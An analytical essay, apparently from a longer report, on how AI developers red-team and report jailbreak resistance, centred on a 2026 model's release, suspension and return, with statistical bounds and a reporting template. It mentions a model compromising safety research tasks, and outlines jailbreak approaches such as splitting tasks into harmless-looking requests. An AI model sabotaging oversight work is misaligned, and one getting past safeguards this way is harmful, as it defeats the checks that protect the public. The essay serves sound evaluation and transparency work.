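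Cautious guesses lead to a different error, which is overstating the risk. If an analyst multiplies five inputs and doubles each one to be safe, the final estimate is 32 times too high. Clymer and colleagues worry that such estimates would amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly. A developer that gets an alarming figure for every release will also learn to ignore it.

They still think an uncertain risk model is generally better than none, and this seems right. A developer that releases an AI model after a clean test has already assumed something about how many attackers there are and how long they will persist. Writing these assumptions down lets other people dispute them. The risk model is more reliable for comparing options than for producing a single risk figure. In the worked example, it shows that lengthening searches would help more than adding testers, and this holds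 for a wide range of guesses about the attackers.

Few developers or institutes seem to have taken up the approach. UK AISI's list of its safeguards research, which runs to November 2026, includes no second safety case for misuse. Anthropic has published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, but a speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* distinguishes that report from work on weapons misuse. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, 2026) draws on safety cases from aviation, nuclear power and other industries to rethink safety cases for AI. Its example includes weapons capabilities, but the paper is mainly about models that deceive their developers.

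OpenAI has a rough counterpart in its internal rules, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes. Staff compile a Safeguards Report that lists the safeguards against each way a release could lead to severe harm and describes how well they work. An internal group then decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. In the uplift model, this is like raising the risk that exists without the assistant, which makes the added risk look smaller. A competitor's weak safeguards could then make a release look more acceptable even though OpenAI's own safeguards were no harder to break.

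## When a clean result is challenged after release

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it reported that testers had found no universal jailbreak. Three days later the US government restricted access to the model over a reported jailbreak, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The company maintained that its clean result still held, and it may well have been right, because the reported jailbreak was apparently narrow. But that does not settle how much the result was worth, or whether it still applied to the model that came back in July.

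### The tests before release

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend important software. As in Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, a probe reads the model's internal activity and passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier. If the system blocks a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 usually answers it instead.

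Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models describes attacks on the cyber safeguards, in which most testers worked from a set of offensive tasks, such as exploiting a software flaw or writing ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that models at the level of its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failed task would point to the safeguards rather than a lack of ability. It expected the safeguards to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", a fairly modest requirement that a test can check.

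| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, later some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable complete attack |
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak, two that each worked on one task |
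| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one method, about five on another | One working Firefox exploit, some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | Probably the same Opus 4.8 version | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
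| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | Inconsistent blocking of borderline requests, no task completed |
| Unnamed partner | Launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards | 30 public jailbreaks | No answers to harmful single questions |

In its launch post, Anthropic cited a bounty in which participants found no universal jailbreaks in "over 1,000 hours of testing". They were attacking Opus 4.8, not Fable 5. Gray Swan, the red-teaming company that ran the bounty with Anthropic, gave the public a version of Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's classifier and a probe trained on the same data. Anthropic considers the two systems similar but not identical, because each probe has to be fitted to its own model.

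The 1,000 hours are also an estimate, which Anthropic gives in the system card as "on the order of 1,000 hours" for the 100,000 attempts. In the tests of its second-generation classifiers, 198,000 attempts took 1,736 hours, and at that pace 100,000 would take about 880 hours. The estimate is reasonable, but "over 1,000" is a little high.

Only the private bounty used Fable 5 itself. If each of its 2,000 submissions took as long as an attempt in the public bounty, participants spent about 20 hours on it. Submissions may have taken much longer, but Anthropic gives no figure. The company has since turned the private bounty into hourly paid work, partly to keep people engaged with such a difficult task.

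Bounty participants had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated attacker could, and it got Fable 5 to complete 5% of its tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their ordinary safeguards. Anthropic doesn't consider the 5% serious because some of the tasks are as simple as encrypting files on a remote server. That is plausible, but tasks this simple are also weak evidence of how well the safeguards would stop a serious attack.

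Two of the testers got opposite results on the launch version of the safeguards. The unnamed partner ran a static test with 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 answered none of its harmful single-turn questions. UK AISI ran an adaptive test, developing its own jailbreak within a few hours, and got Fable 5 to answer questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. The results don't conflict because only UK AISI adapted its attack to the safeguards.

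UK AISI then spent about two more days extending its method to longer tasks in which the model uses tools. It sometimes got the model to take several malicious steps in a row but couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole attack. The institute was still testing when Anthropic released the model, and said that changes to its method might still succeed. It also warned against treating the time it spent as a measure of Fable 5's robustness, because its testing period was short and it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The three days therefore can't be compared with the six hours it needed for GPT-5.5.

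Trajectory Labs came closest to breaking a complete, realistic task. It had developed a method on an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to make it work on the launch configuration, about as long as Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold. It also spent roughly five days on the automated search method that UK AISI published in February. The search produced some answers to single questions and limited progress on longer tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

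Anthropic's launch post was fairly careful. It limited the clean result from outside organisations to "long-form agentic tasks" and mentioned that UK AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's 12 June *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* dropped that qualification and claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. If the measure is the number of questions answered, UK AISI's first jailbreak might count as universal, but the institute didn't report how many questions it worked on. Counting completed attacks makes more sense for cyber, but then the claim has to include that condition. It would have been more informative to say on the day of release that one expert team had got past the safeguards for single questions and was partway to doing so for long tasks.

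### What 1,000 clean hours allow

Even if all of the bounty's 1,000 hours had gone into Fable 5, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one universal jailbreak per 330 hours of comparable effort. The public can easily supply 330 hours. In Anthropic's week-long demonstration in February 2025, the 339 participants who passed the first question spent about 3,700 hours, eleven times that amount.

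If 100 people as skilled as the bounty's participants each attack a new model for four hours a day, they will spend 1,200 hours on it in three days.

| True rate of universal jailbreaks | Chance of a clean 1,000-hour bounty | Chance of at least one within three days of release |
|---|---|---|
| One per 330 hours | 5% | 97% |
| One per 3,300 hours | 74% | 30% |
| One per 33,000 hours | 97% | 4% |

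A clean result is likely in both of the last two rows, so the bounty does little to distinguish them. But the difference between a 30% and a 4% chance of a universal jailbreak in the first three days matters a lot to a developer deciding whether to release.

The bounty gave a clearer warning about narrow jailbreaks. Participants found two in about 1,000 hours, both on simpler tasks that defenders also carry out. At that rate, the 1,200 hours in this example would be expected to produce two or three more. A reader of the system card should therefore have expected somebody to announce a narrow jailbreak within days of the launch, which is roughly what happened.

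Anthropic had planned for challenges after release, and said it aimed to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. It also began keeping all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, including business customers' data, so that staff could study new attacks. Hours of red-teaming measure only how much effort it takes to find a jailbreak, not whether Anthropic would have noticed someone looking for one.

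### Release, suspension and return

Within days of the release, an outside tester known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed Fable 5's safeguards on cyber and chemistry topics. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the alleged method used several AI agents. Anthropic replied that the posted examples showed no real bypass of its core safeguards, and the public evidence doesn't show who is right.

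Fable 5's design makes such claims unusually hard to check. An alarming answer in a Fable 5 session may have come from Opus 4.8, in which case the classifiers worked as Anthropic intended. Users see a notice when the system switches models, but a screenshot can leave it out. If the claim was true, the bounty probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because its participants couldn't automate their attacks much.

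The key report came from researchers at Amazon, who had used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to CNAS (2026), officials heard that Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

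Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it has fewer cyber safeguards. The government approved it on 26 June for a set of US organisations, presumably because it knew who they were. RANE (2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary then announced the end of the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the order. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) calls the settlement a "fragile truce".

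### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic reports that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could all find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. It also reports that every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. From this it concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless, and that the claim of "no universal jailbreak" was still true.

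Other people can check much of this because most of the models are publicly available. But the comparison covers only what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's examples. If the code in those examples contained only easy flaws, Fable 5 and a weaker model would find the same ones. With harder code, the same technique might have led Fable 5 to flaws that no weaker model can find. Anthropic could test this by collecting flaws that only the less guarded Mythos 5 finds and trying the technique on Fable 5 with the same code. Neither its statement of 12 June nor its post of 30 June reports such a test.

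The company's account also changed. On 12 June it described a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and compared the technique to asking the model to review some code and fix its flaws. It didn't mention exploit code until 30 June. In the categories Anthropic published after the model's return, exploit development is high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to block. The exploit code therefore looks like a failure under that category, although an attacker appears to have gained almost nothing from it.

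The government's reasons are harder to assess. Anthropic says the order cited national security authorities without giving specific details, and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. CNAS says officials acted when Anthropic didn't immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model, and that the severity is still in dispute.

A cautious official could have had good reasons even without secret evidence. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept that ability from the public. UK AISI had already got partway through them. Only the company selling the model had given an assurance that the new bypass was minor. Nobody can take back a serious vulnerability once an attacker has it.

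Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". That is probably right if the rule covers every model, since testers can find narrow jailbreaks for all of them. But a government could apply the rule only to models that would be exceptionally dangerous without safeguards, which would leave most releases unaffected. The public evidence favours Anthropic on the vulnerabilities Amazon reported, but there is little public evidence about what else the technique could do.

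A finding from the US testing centre, then called CAISI, might have settled this. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new versions and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the centre's opinion of the old safeguards fits Anthropic's reading better than the government's. But officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public knows its conclusion only from Anthropic, the company being tested. In the sentence reporting that conclusion, Anthropic doesn't say how long CAISI searched, what it counted as a success or whether it had any.

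Anthropic has since promised a faster response. A team will monitor its jailbreak-reporting channels around the clock, and the company will begin deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity. It will also give government testers expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. These measures address the complaint that it was slow to act in June, but they leave the company to confirm a jailbreak's severity itself.

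### How a changed safeguard dates a result

The public had about three days to attack the version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards that UK AISI had tested. By the time the model returned on 1 July, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique.

Earlier clean hours still count after such a change if the new system blocks everything the old one did and more. An attack that works on the new system uses only exchanges that the old one would also have allowed, so a method that fails on the old system must also fail on the new one. This doesn't hold if the developer retrains the classifier and it starts to miss some things it used to catch. Anthropic describes the new classifier as "improved", which could mean that it was added to the old one or replaced it.

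The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and Anthropic says that what occasionally gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. Like OpenAI's 0% for GPT-5.6, this figure covers one known attack, so a variation might still work. The false-alarm figure from the launch, when classifiers stepped in during fewer than 5% of sessions, is also out of date, because Anthropic gave no new percentage when it added the stricter cyber classifier.

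Loosening a safeguard can make an attack work that previously failed. At launch, Fable 5 passed most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. An attacker gained little by disguising a dangerous request as an ordinary medical question, because the system would probably have diverted that too. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, so a disguise that was useless in June might now work.

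Failed attacks on the original biology block are therefore poor evidence about the current one. Anthropic consulted experts on the new rules, but its announcement includes no new red-team hours or counts. It had also changed the model that answers blocked biology questions from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so estimates of how much help a blocked user could still get need updating too.

| Change in 2026 | Earlier failed attacks | Earlier successful attacks |
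|---|---|---|
| New cyber classifier, 1 July | Still count if it only adds blocks | Need retesting |
| Narrower biology classifier, 7 August | Need retesting | Probably still work |
| New model and cyber rules in Fable 5.1, 1 September | Need retesting | Need retesting, and Anthropic now permits some of what they produced |

Replaying logged attempts on the new version would do only part of this retesting.

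### Fable 5.1

Anthropic changed what counts as a jailbreak when it released Fable 5.1. According to its *System Card* (2026), anyone may now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs. Attackers are more likely to need those searches because they often lack the source code. Much of what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do was permitted less than three months after Amazon's report. Gray Swan's automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws in code and, in some scenarios, to write inputs demonstrating them, but neither result counts against the safeguards because Anthropic's policy allows both.

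The rule is sensible, since defenders need to find flaws in their own code, but it makes the two models' records hard to compare. If testers had produced identical transcripts with Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, more of the older model's transcripts would have counted as successful jailbreaks.

The underlying model had also become more dangerous. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 wrote working exploits in 88.4% of trials on a set of Firefox flaws, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 98.0%. A jailbreak that unlocked the same tasks would therefore give an attacker a somewhat more capable model than before.

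Anthropic handled its own automated test well. It had replaced some of the tasks and upgraded the grader, so the 5% from June was no longer a fair baseline. It ran the revised test on both models and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. If it had run the revised test only on Fable 5.1, readers couldn't have told whether a change in the result came from the model or the test.

The outside tests were fairly small:

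| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, 11 candidate breaks on four tasks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, on code | 24 scenarios | Flaws identified, no working exploits |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, on questions | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful answers to two dual-use queries |

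By the hourly formula, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak are consistent with a rate as high as one every 25 hours. The bounty's limit was much tighter, at one every 330 hours, but Trajectory Labs did attack the model that customers use.

Anthropic reviewed the 11 candidates and didn't accept any of them as a complete break by Fable 5.1 alone. One was permitted work. In the other ten, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked harmless, and six of those sessions produced no working exploit. The remaining four did, but a less capable model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. It doesn't report testing this, which would only require giving the four tasks to the weaker model alone and counting how many it completed.

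Anthropic also changed its main claim. In June it reported no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In September it reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, and said the same was still true of Fable 5 and Opus 5. Its example of a critical jailbreak is universal, but also easy to discover and easy to turn into an attack on a highly capable model. If a trusted tester found a universal jailbreak after months of work and kept it confidential, the jailbreak would score zero for discoverability and might well not count as critical. The September claim could therefore be true even if such a jailbreak existed.

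That doesn't mean anyone had found one. Trajectory Labs found none for Fable 5.1, and FAR.AI found none for Fable 5 in July. But the results on how well Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards resist attack don't include any from UK AISI, which had come closest in June. Anthropic also doesn't say there whether UK AISI ever got its attack on Fable 5 to work on long tasks.

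## Reporting a clean result so that others can weigh it

A reader has to compare Anthropic's June and September system cards to notice that UK AISI's results are missing from the later tests of cyber safeguards. Most people see much less, often only a sentence such as "testers found no universal jailbreak". The same sentence could describe a two-month search by 183 people or an afternoon's attempt by one employee.

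### From a vague claim to a usable one

Suppose a developer announces that experts spent hundreds of hours attacking its new model and found no universal jailbreak. The table uses invented entries to show what a reader needs to know before putting much trust in that claim.

| What a reader needs | Entry for the invented test |
|---|---|
| Subject | Biological weapons only |
| Definition of success | One method that gets correct answers to at least eight of ten questions, each with 70% of the helpful-only model's detail |
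| Version and safeguards | Launch version, with refusal training and classifiers on and account bans off |
| Testers and access | Twelve experienced jailbreakers, three from each of four outside firms, using the ordinary chat window without automation |
| Trial unit and count | One person's 40-hour search; 12 searches, no successes |
| Hours | 480 in total, 40 per person |
| Positive control | 11 of the 12 broke last year's model within 40 hours, half of them within 9 |
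| Partial successes | Three testers got answers to one or two questions |
| 95% upper bound | 22% of such testers, or 53% if each firm counts as one trial |
| Changes since | None before launch |

The developer could fit nearly all of this into a short paragraph:

> Twelve experienced outside testers each spent 40 hours trying to get help with biological weapons from the launch version, with account bans off and no automated tools. None found a method that got the model to answer eight of our ten questions, but three got one or two answers. Eleven of the twelve had broken last year's model in the same time. The result is compatible with up to 22% of such testers succeeding, or 53% if we count colleagues at the same firm as a single trial.

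A reader can conclude from this that people like these would find the new model much harder than last year's to jailbreak on biology within 40 hours. The difference between eleven successes and none is far too large to be luck. If the twelve worked independently, the reader can also be 95% confident that fewer than 22% of such people would succeed.

That is the strongest conclusion the test permits. If 15% of such testers could break a system, it would still come out clean about 14% of the time. Nobody tested cyber, used software to search for attacks or kept going past 40 hours, and three testers did get prohibited answers. The original announcement was true, but a reader could easily have thought it covered all of these.

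### The less obvious fields in Kaur's template

Kaur proposes a 22-field template that a developer would fill in for each subject and model before using a clean result in a safety case. It covers the trial unit, the counts, the positive control and the upper bound. It has no fields for active safeguards, testers' access, hours or partial successes, all of which mattered in the Fable 5 tests.

One of Kaur's fields is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest difference or failure rate the developer designed the test to find. The developer has to choose it before the test and report the power, the chance of finding an effect of that size. The invented test had about an 80% chance of producing at least one success if 13% of such testers could break the system. A developer that cared about a 2% rate would have seen from this, before paying anyone, that twelve testers weren't enough.

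The evidentiary threshold is how much a clean result must lower the odds that the safeguards are weak before the developer will release the model. Kaur wants developers to publish the starting odds behind the threshold, and how bad they consider releasing a model with weak safeguards compared with holding back one with strong safeguards. Readers who disagree can then put in their own numbers and see whether the result still meets the threshold.

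The template also includes the testers' success rates against systems known to be weak and systems known to be strong. Kaur observes that developers routinely build reference models that could serve as positive controls, but that almost none report how often their testers got harmful answers from these models.

Three fields address whether the result extends beyond the test prompts. Semantic consistency measures whether the system treats different wordings of the same request alike. The out-of-distribution gap is the difference in results between known kinds of attack and kinds that the developer kept out of training. Distributional coverage measures how closely the test prompts resemble what people actually send.

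Kaur tried the last of these on two public benchmarks and 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of text similarity, prompts within the benchmarks scored 0.18 and 0.19 against one another, but only about 0.06 against the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary users, so this doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attack traffic that would allow that comparison.

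The "claim licensed" field is probably the most useful. The developer enters the strongest statement from Kaur's ranked list that its sample size supports. For example, 520 clean prompts support a claim of a tenfold shift in the odds if weak systems fail on one prompt in 100, but only the upper bound if they fail on one in 10,000.

For very rare failures, the developer must use the last field to admit that no practical number of prompts could settle the matter. Even 100,000 clean prompts can't halve the odds if the weak system fails less often than about once in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises developers to say so and to name the other evidence they are relying on.

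Few developers will fill in all 22 fields, and some of the entries would be guesses that look like measurements if reported to two decimal places. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* warns that large attack counts similarly give false precision when readers don't know how many prompts were duplicates or what counted as success. It recommends recording missing information as a limitation instead of filling the gap with an assumption. A developer that fills in the ten rows of the invented table honestly would be well ahead of current practice.

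### What reviewers found in developers' documents

Kaur made a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, looking for the numbers that the template requires. Only one result in them included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None included the information about related prompts that a reader needs to interpret such counts. The nine documents include Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, so the one result may well be that report's four prompts out of 328.

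Kaur is publishing the full audit separately, so outsiders can't yet check the count. Newer documents may do better. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 gives both the number of dual-use queries (100) and the number of useful answers (two) for one of its outside tests.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers wrote it in June 2026, while the models were offline. They assessed how open the documents were and how much an outsider could verify, but did not test the models themselves.

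They found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results. Some depend on internal testing software or very large computing budgets, and others on settings that customers can't use. The OpenAI and Google cards had similar problems. Anthropic disclosed more than either company about how its models compare with others and about test questions that had leaked into training data, but it had stopped giving some details about such leaks.

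The Simula researchers' sharpest criticism is that Anthropic reported declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. The card includes a UK AISI finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The model's defences against prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack an AI model, had also weakened. The researchers found comparable declines in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation. None of these results concern prohibited answers, but a developer could place a failed safeguard test beneath a similar headline.

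Simula also objects to a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without telling the user. Such a safeguard could distort outside tests, because a tester who gets a vague, faulty answer can't tell whether her jailbreak failed, the model lacked the knowledge, or the safeguard degraded the answer. She might record the attack as a failure even though the system would have answered properly in another session. Developers should at least tell testers about such measures, even if they keep them from the public.

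Samadi, in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, reviewed an overlapping set of documents that also included Meta's report on its Muse Spark model. Samadi holds that an outsider should be able to follow the argument from a measured behaviour to a safety claim, then to the mitigations and the remaining risk. Without those links, the reader gets only a summary of "institutional judgement". This standard is less demanding than Kaur's template and easier to apply to the parts of a card without numbers.

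### How the newest documents report safeguard tests

OpenAI published two accounts of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards on the same day in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls the model "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT‑5.6 Sol" and credits internal and external testing, but gives no count, number of hours or upper bound for the jailbreak tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is much more informative. It describes how OpenAI generated the attacks, gives 95% confidence intervals for the fixed list, and warns that the jailbreak section covers only the model's own refusals, without the classifiers that protect customers.

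The system card also has a dated change log. On 9 September OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability in other settings, and on 22 September it corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted. With a similar log for safeguards, readers could see when a clean result had gone out of date.

Google split its account of Gemini 4 Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*. In the card, Google summarizes the red-team results by saying they "satisfied required launch thresholds". For both cyber harm and chemical and biological harm, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on which requests the safeguards cover and on how well they withstand attack. Mowshowitz found the safety report frustrating because he often couldn't tell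 what its scores meant.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in November. In a summary quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company says it adjusted how the models refuse high-risk requests "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance".

| Document | What the developer states | What a reader can't learn from that statement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra safety overview | More robust than Sol; retests of old jailbreaks and new automated attacks | Counts, hours, definition of success, upper bound |
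| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, jailbreak section | Source of the attacks, scoring, confidence intervals, production safeguards off | How the complete product would fare |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 system card | Hours and requests for one outside tester, prompts for another, candidate breaks and why Anthropic rejected them | How UK AISI would have fared; whether a weaker model alone could finish the disputed tasks |
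| Google, Gemini 4 Argon model card | Red-team results met the launch thresholds | The thresholds and the scores |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.2 summary | Jailbreak resistance fell and OpenAI adjusted refusals | The size of the fall and how much of it remains |

Anthropic's card is the best of these on outside testing, because readers can calculate a bound from the testing hours it reports and dispute its reasons for rejecting the candidates. The GPT-6.2 summary deserves credit for admitting a decline, which few companies include in their highlights. Google's sentence is the weakest, because a developer that sets its own thresholds and doesn't publish them can meet them with almost any result.

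Most people never read a system card. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian news report on the model's general release, repeats Google's claim that the model blocks more chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear prompts than earlier models. The article gives no figure for this claim, though it does report that the model follows hidden instructions in prompt injection attacks 0.7% of the time. If a developer wants journalists to report a count, it has to include one in the announcement.

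### When "more robust" means something

Comparative claims need more supporting information than a claim of safety, even though they sound more modest. Chouldechova and colleagues, whose work Kaur summarises, used measurement theory to ask when attack success rates can be compared across systems, and concluded that the necessary conditions are rarely met. Kaur explains that part of the difficulty is that a success rate depends on the attack method, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the sampling as well as on the model, so it can change even if the model stays the same.

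Running identical prompts on both models removes some of these differences but can introduce another. Suppose an old and a new model are equally robust, and each fails on an independently random 100 of 1,000 known jailbreaks. On average, ten jailbreaks work on both. If the developer tests both models on the 100 that broke the old one, the old model will refuse none of them and the new model about 90. A test built from the new model's failures would show the reverse.

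OpenAI's fixed list for Astra has a version of this problem. Its attacking models wrote the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI says those models' lower scores are "expected" for that reason. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used in Astra's training. This guards against Astra having learned the attacks, but those prompts could still favour Astra if that attacker had also developed its attacks against earlier models. If OpenAI chose its cyber jailbreak prompts in the same way, the refusal rates on them may exaggerate Astra's improvement over Sol.

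OpenAI's test with adaptive attackers is a fairer comparison, because the attackers respond to whichever model they face. OpenAI also held these attackers out of training, and Astra again did better than its predecessors. The company counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the attempts allowed, so the score depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of working, the same model would score 98% with one attempt and 36% with fifty.

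The choice of earlier model also affects how good a result looks. Mowshowitz accuses Google of comparing Argon sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash and sometimes with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so that Argon always looks better. His clearest example concerns sycophancy rather than a prohibited subject, but a developer could do the same with jailbreak results. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* gave safety results as changes from an earlier model, and noted that they came from automated tests, not red teaming. Such changes are hard to interpret without the starting rate, because a fall of two percentage points could be from 3% to 1% or from 42% to 40%.

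Outside groups can avoid some of this by attacking every developer's model in the same way, as FAR.AI did with four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Identical conditions make the ranking fair, but a clean result still shows only that the model withstood this particular search. UK AISI, which had better access, found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of its own testing.

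Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards, for 54 models. On chemical weapons, the figure is 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of breaking Neon within 12 attempts and Astra within 50. Astra is harder to break, but a patient person could make 50 attempts in a day or two. These figures can't be compared with a developer's count of universal jailbreaks, which is a much stricter measure.

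Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines five tests into one index, and models score higher on it by refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. A single index is convenient for a company choosing a model, but Kaur points out that rescoring or combining results can't add evidence that the original results lacked, so a high rank doesn't make up for a small test.

### What can stay secret

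Developers have a strong case for withholding some details, most obviously a working jailbreak. Failed attempts can help attackers too. The twelve testers in the invented example spent 480 hours, mostly on ideas that didn't work, and a published log would spare an attacker much of that effort. If all three partial successes concerned the same stage of making a weapon, disclosing that would show an attacker where to start. The questions may also reveal which steps experts consider hardest.

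Most of what a reader needs is less sensitive. An attacker who learns that twelve people failed, or that the upper bound is 22%, still doesn't know how to succeed. Reporting that a jailbreak took six hours might encourage someone to try, but OpenAI has published that figure for GPT-5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private but publishes every model's result.

The developer decides what is too dangerous to publish and can easily label embarrassing results as dangerous. A reasonable remedy is to give the complete record to an independent body and publish a summary of the design and counts. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* suggests restricted annexes and controlled archives for the sensitive material. It also mentions hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file. A developer could publish the hash of its test log on release day. Anyone later given the log could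 recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had altered the log, while the published hash reveals nothing useful about the contents.

The independent body would check that the summary includes every campaign, and that graders applied the scoring rule the developer wrote before testing. This is much easier if the developer has registered its plans in advance. Kaur recommends registering the subjects, the failure rates the test should detect, the sampling method and the criteria for release. Kaur also recommends that independent evaluators judge whether the design could support the claim, and that independent bodies keep test questions that developers can't train on.

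No existing organisation quite fits the role. The US centre has stopped publishing its assessments, and UK AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so some of the companies it ranks are its customers.

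An archive of the most dangerous jailbreaks would also be a target for theft, so the body might do better to inspect the sensitive files on the developer's premises than keep copies. It would still need the right to say publicly, without the developer's permission, that a summary was misleading. In the earlier example of four invited groups and three published clean reports, the body could announce that one of the four tests had found a universal jailbreak.
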